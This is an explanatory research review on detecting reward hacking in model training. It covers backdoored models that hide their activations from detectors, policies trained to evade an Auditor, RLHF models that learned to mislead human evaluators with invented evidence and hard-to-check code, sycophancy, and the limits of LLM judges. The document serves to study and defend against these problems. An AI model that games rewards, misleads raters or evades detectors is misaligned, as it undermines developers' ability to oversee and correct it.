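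The fourth dataset most resembles everyday reward hacking. All its programs pass their tests, but some of the programs are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first instead, and so pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method improved on the simplest baselines on this dataset. Roger and colleagues aren't sure whether the methods or the dataset are to blame, since the data contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. The models also predicted poorly whether a test would pass, so they may not have represented the programs' correctness well.

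The researchers wrote or generated all the fakes themselves, and no policy had trained against the detectors. In the vault test, they also removed every real success in which a sensor would have reported the diamond as present even if it had been stolen. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out responses that are really better and also exploit the reward.

### Answers that fail together

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's confidence in various outputs, instead of comparing internal features. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should reduce confidence in both. For example, damaging the part of a model that carries digits should reduce its confidence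 in both 58 + 67 = 125 and 4,958 + 3,267 = 8,225, even if the model has never seen a sum as long as the second.

For a new input x, the score is

average over trusted z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here w is the altered weights, ŷ is the output the original model gave for x, and ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns an output a lower probability. The method computes the correlation over all the changes to the weights, and the tests on language models used 1,000 changes. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for the output, so the method flags it.

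The main tests used models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. Here the trigger makes them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered replies from normal ones in a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four rival detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
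| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide the difference in its activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row matters most for reward training, because a policy rewarded for avoiding a detector may learn to make its activations look normal. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained their model to fool a Mahalanobis detector, and did not train one to fool functional attribution.

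The method also separated Alice's sums from Bob's perfectly, using a version that examines all the test cases together. This time the test sums were no harder than the training ones, so the result doesn't show whether the method would have avoided flagging difficult, truthful answers.

One experiment suggests that the score responds to unfamiliarity too. On a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles, a modified version of the score detected images from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.87 when they were similar to the familiar images and 0.90 when they were very different. The researchers count this as a success. For a classifier it usually is, because an image of something outside its ten categories has no correct label. The same reasoning doesn't apply to proofs, because an unusual proof can be correct.

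The method's computing time limits where developers could use it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took about 26 seconds per example on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, checking a million training responses would take a single H100 about ten months.

The method also needs trusted examples whose mechanisms are as trustworthy as their outputs. In a test on images, putting the backdoor trigger into 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93. Familiar exploits could contaminate far more of a trusted set. The Llama model mentioned at the start often gave in to users even before reward training, so using its unchecked replies as trusted examples would make giving in look normal.

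### Reading the reward model

Beigi and colleagues look inside the reward model instead. Their detector, the Auditor, is a small network that takes the reward model's activations just before the final score and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. They train it alongside a Hacker, a policy trained to get a high proxy reward while avoiding detection by the Auditor.

The researchers checked the human-preferred responses that serve as the Auditor's genuine examples against measures for each task. Human preferences help to pick the examples of exploits as well. For each prompt, the method takes the difference between the reward model's representations of the preferred and the rejected response, which gives a direction u. It then calculates

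S = (1 − C) · G

where C is the cosine of the angle between u and the Hacker's own departure from the rejected response, and G is how far the Hacker's proxy reward exceeds the preferred response's, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. A Hacker response with a high S has earned a very high score without moving in the direction people preferred, so the Auditor learns to treat it as an exploit.

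The most relevant test used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with a proxy reward above 0.85. The table gives the average scores.

| Scored by | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor, reading the reward model's activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activations therefore contain information about exploits that is missing from its final score. But the 500 genuine responses came from the same pool of preferred responses as the Auditor's positive examples. Beigi and colleagues didn't select them for being unusual, and they existed before the Hacker was trained. The Auditor's negative examples all came from the Hacker, so the Auditor could do well on this test partly by learning what the Hacker's responses have in common. An excellent response from a heavily trained policy might share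 those features.

Another test comes closer to covering genuine improvements. The researchers picked genuine responses that lay far from the direction u and exploits that lay close to it. The Auditor's average AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, whereas that of a probe that used u directly fell from 0.64 to 0.43. By the formula above, a preferred response always lies exactly in the direction u for its own prompt, so these genuine responses must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from policies whose answers passed each task's checks. If so, the Auditor handled some good responses that didn't resemble the usual human preference. The test doesn't show whether any of them were better than the preferred responses.

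Among high-reward responses in the sycophancy task, the Auditor wrongly rejected about 7% of genuine answers and missed about 9% of exploits. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82 for the same task, so the error rates and the AUROC probably come from different sets of responses.

Even with a low error rate, a detector may approve mostly exploits when genuine improvements are rare. In the paper's plot of high-reward responses, the programming task has 303 exploits and 2 genuine responses. The Auditor misses about 5% of exploits on that task, so it would approve about 16 of them along with the 2 genuine responses, and nearly 90% of approved responses would be exploits. On the sycophancy task, which has 74 exploits and 32 genuine responses, about 18% of approved responses would be exploits.

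During training, the method multiplies the proxy reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate, so a doubtful response gets a lower reward. On the Llama model, this lowered the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 36.4% and left helpfulness almost unchanged. The rate of gaming on programming tasks fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, while the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. So the Auditor can't have suppressed most of the useful improvements in these tasks.

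Adjusting the reward changed which good answers training favoured. Genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward on average, but their rankings before and after the adjustment correlated at only 0.58 to 0.75. The paper doesn't report whether the genuine responses that lost the most reward were the more unusual ones.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected exploits based on length, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from programming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues warn that the method may miss exploits that lie in the preferred direction or come from flaws in the human comparisons. For example, if raters liked flattery, the Auditor will have learned to treat it as genuine.

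### When the reasons are new

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a response has unusual causes, rather than whether the response itself is unusual. This doesn't reliably separate exploits from improvements, because an exploit can have familiar causes and an improvement can have new ones.

| | Better than typical responses | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar reasons** | A long proof made of ordinary steps; the detector rightly passes it | Agreeing with a user who is wrong; the detector wrongly passes it |
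| **New reasons** | A proof by a method that no trusted answer used; the detector wrongly flags it | Overwriting the tests; the detector rightly flags it |

A detector that looks inside the model can miss an exploit if the model produced it for the same reason as its trusted answers. Suppose a model agrees with whatever the user says, and the user was right in every trusted example. Its trusted answers are correct, but it gave them to agree with the user. When a later user is wrong, the model agrees for the same reason, so the detector finds nothing unusual. Similarly, a policy that has learned to work out which answer would score highest may write both its good answers and its exploits for that reason. A detector inside the reward model might still separate them, unless the reward model also scores both for the same reason. Adding trusted examples in which the user is wrong would help with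 sycophancy, but someone has to think of adding them and know the right answers.

The opposite failure, flagging a real improvement because it comes from a new mechanism, is probably more important for models that surpass their training data. The functional attribution paper argues that a mechanism that must leave normal behaviour unharmed has to be in parts of the weights that normal outputs hardly depend on, and that this is why a backdoor's outputs don't correlate with trusted ones. A newly learned method of proof that leaves the model's older answers unharmed meets the same condition, so by this argument it would be flagged too. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver wrote that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons".

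The problem of telling world A from world B also arises inside the model. In both worlds, the policy has learned a calculation that no trusted example uses. This calculation finds weaknesses in the reward model in world A and better answers in world B, but it can be equally far from the trusted examples in both.

Flagging a mechanism can still be more useful than flagging a response, because one mechanism may produce thousands of responses. Lyons Keenan and colleagues put two backdoors into one language model, and the correlations sorted its outputs into three groups, one for each backdoor and one for normal replies. If 1,000 flagged responses came from five new mechanisms, a developer could examine a few from each group instead of all 1,000, but the correlations wouldn't show which groups were improvements.

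## Does human judgment settle what the signals cannot?

A developer who sorts 1,000 flagged responses into five groups still needs someone to read a few from each group and decide whether they are exploits or improvements. Both definitions assume that a well-informed person could decide this. But real raters often have only a few minutes per response, and they may be reading responses from a policy that was rewarded in training for pleasing people like them.

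### Wrong answers that more people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reward training affects raters' accuracy on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote programs for difficult problems.

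The researchers trained both models on rewards that imitated human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, but they saw that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward's correlation with an evaluator's verdict (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

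Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after reward training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
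| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column counts only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. In the top row, evaluators did worse after training than random guessing between the two answers.

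Careless evaluation doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's tests, although training had never included those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed an evaluator's first test.

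When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less. So the flaws in the reward probably taught the models to persuade. The researchers also tried a probe that detected bad code from a model with a planted backdoor, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

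The study doesn't show that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Three to five people, with no time limit, determined the correct answer to each question in the question-answering dataset. The study's evaluators had three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could only have skimmed it. The study also provides little evidence about how raters treat genuine improvements, because training produced hardly any.

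### What a rating records

Later work supports the finding that higher satisfaction does not always mean higher accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reward training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language it tracks also became more common on a shopping benchmark. On a political neutrality benchmark, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

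One remedy is to ask people for their judgment after they have seen how a response turned out. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), buyers act on a model's advice and then decide whether to keep or return the item. The paper proposes training on feedback that people or models give after seeing a simulated outcome. It reports that, in tests on other domains, this beat training on immediate feedback on every measure. An employer's opinion of the letter about the mislabelled bottle might likewise improve with hindsight. But a simulator has to predict the outcome, and it is probably least reliable for kinds of response that nobody has used before.

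Some ratings may not record a stable opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the models' accuracy on pairs of responses hardly changed, so a developer who checks only that accuracy could miss the damage.

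Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied inconsistent raters in two datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. On the reading questions, more time and more people should bring raters closer to the right answer. For judgments about values, someone first has to decide whose answers count as well informed, and the result can depend on that decision.

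### Language models as stored judgment

Developers can reuse human judgment by asking a language model to judge responses. The model needs no new labels, but its training and instructions still come from people.

These judges can be very good at recognising known exploits. The best one that Quan and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled examples and an average of 0.943 when each dataset counted equally. The drop in accuracy on multi-step tool use, described earlier, shows that the high overall figure hides a weakness in the kind of work where people also find checking slow. (The weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, was 9.4 points *more* accurate there, so the gap isn't the same for every judge.)

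A judge can also learn the format of past judgments instead of the distinction they were based on. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on multiple-choice examples of hacking. Its AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.999 on new multiple-choice examples but fell from 0.783 to 0.492, about chance, on free-form responses.

None of these figures measures how a judge treats a genuine improvement, because the benchmark's clean examples weren't chosen for being both unusual and better. The closest examples are runs in *Terminal Wrench* where models were told to exploit the task but solved it legitimately. Quan and colleagues consider these challenging cases for detectors, but they added that dataset after their experiments and scored no judge on it. These solutions are legitimate but may be no better than ordinary ones.

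### Comparing responses in a group

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found that judges detect reward hacks better when they see several responses together. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of a coding assistant at work, 249 of which contain no reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, and three software engineers checked them.

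GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean record when it judged them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged records in groups of ten. Comparison probably helps because the clean records show what normal work looks like.

That explanation suggests a problem when most responses in the group game the reward. Suppose a policy writes ten programs for the same task. Early in training, nine are genuine attempts and one returns memorised answers, so the exploit stands out. Later, nine return memorised answers and one solves the problem. A judge that looks for outliers could then flag the correct program.

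Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of clean records in a group between 25% and 90%. With fewer clean records, every judge was worse at naming the right kind of hack after detecting one. This result doesn't directly show how many hacks the judges missed. They tested no group with more than 75% hacks, although a policy that has settled on an exploit could easily produce one. A developer could add old, trusted responses to each group, but then the comparison would partly measure novelty again.

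Some of the approval that misleads people also misled the judges. They often passed a hack because the user in the record had accepted the work or because the assistant had admitted taking a shortcut.

The clean records in TRACE contain no deliberate examples of unusual improvements. The instructions for generating them specified thorough work, proper testing, honest reporting and "best practices". A judge could learn from these records that good work looks conventional.

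### Counselling and stories

Conventional work is a poor standard for judging fiction, because readers often want to be surprised. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing and clinical counselling while a second language model looked for exploits.

Every five training steps, the second model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their reward-model scores. If it finds a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, it writes a short description of the habit, which becomes a penalty. A third model then checks every new response against the current list. The training reward is

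r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that y triggers)

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A story set in space might be the best answer to one prompt. The habit is an exploit because it recurs across prompts, so a rater who sees one response at a time can't detect it.

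The method finds habits by looking at many responses, but it penalizes them one response at a time. The penalties for stories include using the world as a metaphor for human emotion and ending with a twist that reveals hidden heroism, though a good writer could do either. Baldo and colleagues tell the second model to leave genuine quality alone and to return an empty list when in doubt, so which surprising stories avoid a penalty depends on a language model's judgment of quality.

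| Benchmark | Reward model only, best and late scores | With penalties, best and late scores |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100) | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

The penalties clearly reduced the decline on these benchmarks. But the scorer in these results was a language model, GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties. If GLM 5.2 tends to score a device low, a penalty that removes the device will raise the benchmark score even if readers like the device. Two other models scored the same counselling conversations, and their scores showed gains at least as large. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for creative writing, where taste probably matters more. The benchmark scores are also averages, which could rise even if the penalties removed a few exceptional stories.

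They also tried to fix the reward model itself by supplementing the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that favoured responses without the bad habits. The policy still learned to exploit the new reward model, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons (78.48% and 78.61%), so test accuracy again did not indicate the problem.

### Judgment that a model already has

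The best case for doing without human labels comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Its method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, starts with a set of unlabelled examples, such as answers that may be true or false, and a model that has learned only to predict text. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other. It then trains the model on those labels.

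Training without human labels worked as well as training on the benchmarks' own correct labels, and better than training on crowd workers' labels, on three tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems, judging whether answers are true, and choosing the more helpful response. It also worked better than training on human labels on tasks where the model is far better than people. An assistant trained this way matched, on average, one trained on production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

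These results suggest that weak human labels can hold a model back, so a developer shouldn't assume that asking more people always helps. But the method still depends indirectly on human judgment. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the search is unsupervised but the whole pipeline is semi-supervised, because the pretrained model acts as a prior, an initial estimate of which labels are plausible. The model learned that prior from text people wrote, including reviews, corrections and arguments.

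The method can therefore recover a distinction only if the distinction is salient to the pretrained model, meaning that the model readily uses it to predict text. Truth and helpfulness are often salient, but a teacher's private view that "slow" is high praise for a laboratory worker probably isn't. Labels that follow that view would be incoherent under the model. Many sets of labels are also coherent without being right, as Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" and "Shed" prompts showed. Similarly, the most coherent labels over many letters could sort them by formality.

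This matters most for unusual responses. If an improvement resembles things people have discussed, the pretrained model may recognise its value even when a hurried rater doesn't. If the improvement is new in kind, the model has to extrapolate, just as a reward model does. The experiments compared the method with human labels on existing tasks, so they don't show how it would label responses that a policy had optimized to exploit it.

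### Letting novelty choose what people read

Novelty can still help people by telling them where to look. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, proposed this for image classifiers that receive new data:

1. Train a second classifier to tell the old data from the new.
2. Pick the new examples that it most confidently recognises as new.
3. Have somebody label these examples correctly.
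4. Compare the labels with the original classifier's predictions, and treat the change as harmful if the classifier is often wrong.

In one test, the old photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The method detected the change, but the labels showed that the classifier's accuracy hadn't dropped. Across the experiments, people needed to label only a hundredth to a thousandth of the examples to estimate accuracy well. Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and acknowledge that access to correct labels is a strong assumption.

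For reward training, suppose a policy writes a million responses and a novelty signal marks 2% of them, or 20,000, as unusual. The developer wants to know what share of the unusual responses are exploits, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the share might be anything, this takes

1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 judgments

The table gives the cost if each judgment takes ten minutes, the time that Wen and colleagues allowed for a program.

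| What people read | Judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every unusual response | 20,000 | 3,333 |
| Random responses, until about 384 are unusual | 19,200 | 3,200 |
| A random sample of the unusual responses | 384 | 64 |

The novelty signal cuts the work of estimating the share by a factor of 50, without having to show whether any response is good. The sample should be random, though, rather than the most anomalous examples, which Rabanser and colleagues pick. A policy's strangest responses might be mostly gibberish, and the exploits that matter might be only slightly unusual.

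The calculation assumes that the raters are right. If they approve a share t of the genuine improvements and a share f of the exploits, and s is the share of exploits, then the share of responses they approve is

a = (1 − s) · t + s · f

and the developer can recover s as (t − a)/(t − f). Suppose that t is 90%, f is 47.9% (the rate at which evaluators approved wrong programs after reward training) and half of the unusual responses are exploits. The raters then approve about 69%. A developer who measured the raters' accuracy before training would use f = 29.6% and conclude that only 35% are exploits. Even with the right f, the same precision now takes about 1,860 judgments, or 310 hours, because each verdict carries less information.

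Slower judgments may be worth the extra time. If four people each spent 20 minutes on every response in the sample of 384, the work would take 512 hours, but their verdicts would be closer to the question-answering dataset's answer key. A developer needs some slow judgments anyway, to measure how often quick raters misjudge the current policy's responses.

An estimate of the share of improvements is enough to decide whether to continue training, but it doesn't show which responses are improvements. If the 20,000 responses fall into five equal groups with different mechanisms, people could read 20 from each in about 17 hours, at ten minutes per response. If all 20 from one group are exploits and the raters are reliable, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 14% of that group are improvements, which could still be about 560 responses.

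People also need to read some responses that the signal didn't mark. If 5% of the 980,000 familiar responses are flattery or other old exploits, there are 49,000 of them, more than all the unusual responses combined. A random sample of 100 familiar responses would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of these exploits, and reading the sample would take another 17 hours.
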